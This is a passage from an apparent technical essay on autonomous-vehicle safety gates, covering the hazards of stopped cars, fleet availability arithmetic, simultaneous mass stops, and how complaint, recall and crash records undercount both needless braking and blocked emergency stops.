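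These crashes are relevant to a gate's fallback, whatever caused the cars to stop. A driver approaching a stationary car at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 109 m to stop. On a dark freeway, the driver may not recognise in time that the car ahead is stationary. A soft stop reduces the risk while the car is slowing, but it still leaves the car stationary in the lane unless the fallback can also steer to the shoulder.

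The risk seems lower in cities. NHTSA reviewed cases in which Cruise's cars had become immobilised and found that none had led to a crash or injury. It concluded that the danger depends heavily on where the car stops and whether its hazard lights make it visible. Claims Journal reported that when the agency opened its investigation, it described both cars that braked hard and cars that became immobilised as "unexpected roadway obstacles".

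### Availability

Engineers calculate availability, the share of time in which the system keeps driving, from the mean time between stops (MTBS), which is the average driving time before something halts the car, and the mean time to recover (MTTR), which is how long the car then takes to resume:

availability = MTBS / (MTBS + MTTR)

An illustrative fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 15 hours a day, drives 15,000 hours a day. If its gate stops a car falsely once in 100 hours, the fleet has 150 false stops a day. If each stop takes 10 minutes to clear, the fleet loses 25 car-hours a day and availability is 100/(100 + 0.167), or 99.83%. On average, between one and two cars are stopped this way at any moment. Moneywise puts Waymo's fleet at 3,000 cars in 11 US cities. Under the same assumptions, that fleet would have 450 false stops a day, or about 41 per city.

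One false stop in 100 hours is a strict target for a z-score gate, because at ten decisions a second it allows only one flag in 3.6 million decisions. To meet it, a gate on one attribute needs a threshold of about 5.1 SD if the attribute is normally distributed, or about 10.7 SD if it follows the Laplace distribution. With the SD of 0.8 m/s² from the running example, those thresholds allow braking of up to 4.1 and 8.5 m/s², and only the second would allow the emergency stop for the pedestrian. A fleet could therefore meet its availability target with a gate that rejects every hard emergency stop.

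Availability also measures lost time rather than danger. If each car made one needless three-second slowdown every 100 hours, availability would still be above 99.999%, yet any of those slowdowns could cause a rear-end crash. A car that waits for ten minutes in a quiet side street lowers availability but hardly endangers anyone.

### Many stops at once

The calculation above assumes that cars stop independently of each other, but one cause can stop many cars. When a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped or waited for remote help at the same time. Fortune's *A San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos ordered* (2026) describes how a prankster brought 50 of the cars to a single street. The cars went where customers had sent them, so this was not a false alarm, but it shows how easily one action can concentrate part of a fleet.

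A gate can create such a cause because every car in a fleet usually runs the same software with the same thresholds. If a burst water main diverts traffic through a sharp double bend, and the correct path exceeds the gate's limit on steering rate, the gate rejects it in every car that arrives, and each one stops behind the last. A software update with a wrongly set limit would be worse, because it would affect every city on the same day.

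Simultaneous stops are worse than independent stops at the same average rate because only a limited number of people can help the cars recover. Suppose the illustrative fleet has six remote operators, who each need 10 minutes per car. If the stops were independent, more than six cars would need help at once less than 0.2% of the time, so almost no car would wait. The table shows the effect of simultaneous stops, ignoring any further stops during the backlog.

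| Pattern of stops | Average time to recover | Last car moves after | Car-hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 spread over the day | About 10 minutes | Not applicable | 25 |
| 150 at the same moment | 2 hours 10 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes | 325 |
| All 1,000 at the same moment | 14 hours | 28 hours | 14,000 |

If the whole fleet stopped once a year, the daily average would rise only from 150 stops to 153, and the mean time between stops would fall from 100 hours to about 98. Few managers would notice that change in a monthly report. But the fleet would lose 14,000 car-hours in that one event, more than the 9,125 it would lose to ordinary false stops in the whole year.

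Ten minutes of operator time per car is also optimistic in a mass stop, because cars that stop at the same junctions block each other, other traffic and the vehicles sent to collect them. More operators would shorten the queue, but the company would have to pay them on normal days too, when they would have almost nothing to do. A fallback that lets the car pull over without help would reduce the demand on operators.

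### What complaints, recalls and injury logs leave out

The cases above count different things, so their totals are not comparable.

| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports or events | What the count includes | Crashes | Crashes per 100 reports or events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | 695,000 | 25,900 | Complaints to NHTSA and Tesla's own records | 0 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | Almost 3 million | 1,294 | Complaints to NHTSA | 31 | 2.4 |
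| Honda Insight and Passport | About 295,000 | 475 | Reports in NHTSA's inquiry | 3 | 0.6 |
| Daimler trucks | About 250,000 | 347 | Reports in NHTSA's inquiry | 24 | 6.9 |
| Cruise robotaxis | 1,194 | 7,632 | Braking beyond set thresholds | 10 | 0.13 |
| Zoox robotaxis | 258 | 4 | Collisions only | 4 | 100 |

The last column mostly reflects how each count was made. Zoox's cars also braked hard without colliding, but the published total includes only crashes. Owners probably complain more readily after a crash than after a fright, which raises the figures for Honda and Daimler. Part of the difference between Tesla and Daimler may be real, since a truck's emergency system can bring it to a stop, whereas the Tesla drivers could press the accelerator and drive on.

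Complaints to a regulator can also miss most events. Tesla held 25,731 reports of unexpected braking, about 22 times the 1,182 that NHTSA had received, and many drivers presumably told neither. Even the crash reports that companies must file are incomplete, since one of the four Zoox collisions fell outside the rule that requires them. Many reported crashes are also very minor. Researchers estimated that only 22% of 736 public-road crashes involving automated driving were serious enough for a police report, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. A regulator also depends on the manufacturer for data. NHTSA had more than 20 reports about the Fisker Ocean's emergency braking when it closed its inquiry, but it had received incomplete answers from Fisker, which had filed for bankruptcy, according to The Brake Report's *Fisker Ocean AEB investigation closes*.

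Calculating a rate requires a denominator, such as miles driven or cars on the road, and most of these documents give at most the number of cars. Comparing similar vehicles is one way around this. In its Volkswagen Atlas investigation, NHTSA reviewed 264 reports from the 2018 and 2019 model years, compared the vehicles with other Volkswagens, and continued its inquiry for the 2019 model year only. Such a comparison can identify an unusually bad model, but it can't show whether the usual rate is acceptable.

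Waymo reports that its cars drove about 171 million miles without a human driver up to the end of 2025. It calculates that they had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. These figures do not separate out needless braking. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of 78 serious crashes, found that other drivers made serious mistakes in many of them and that Waymo's cars, when they did err, were almost always too cautious. One, for example, stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. A fleet can therefore have a low crash rate overall even if needless stops make up much of its remaining mistakes.

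These sources cannot be used to count the correct manoeuvres that a gate blocks. A driver feels a car brake for nothing and may complain. But if a gate blocks a necessary stop and the pedestrian jumps clear, the passenger may notice nothing unusual, and the pedestrian cannot know that the planner had tried to brake. If the car hits the pedestrian, the crash report will describe a car that failed to brake, which looks the same as a perception failure unless investigators obtain the gate's log. Uber's one-second hold became public through an investigation into a death.

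There could be many such cases. In the 100-car study, drivers had about one near-crash every 57 hours of driving. If the illustrative fleet met dangerous situations at that rate, it would face about 260 a day, and a gate that blocked 1% of the correct responses would block two or three manoeuvres daily. The true number could be lower, because an automated car may cause fewer of its own near-crashes than a human driver, but owners' complaints would not reveal it either way.

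This gap biases the field record in favour of strict gates. If a developer lowered a braking limit from 9 to 3 m/s², complaints about needless braking would probably fall within weeks, while the additional collisions with pedestrians might take years to distinguish from chance. The decline in reports about Teslas does not show that this happened there, because emergency braking remained a separate system. But NHTSA counted only unexpected slowdowns in its closing report, so the report could not have revealed any increase in missed or late braking.
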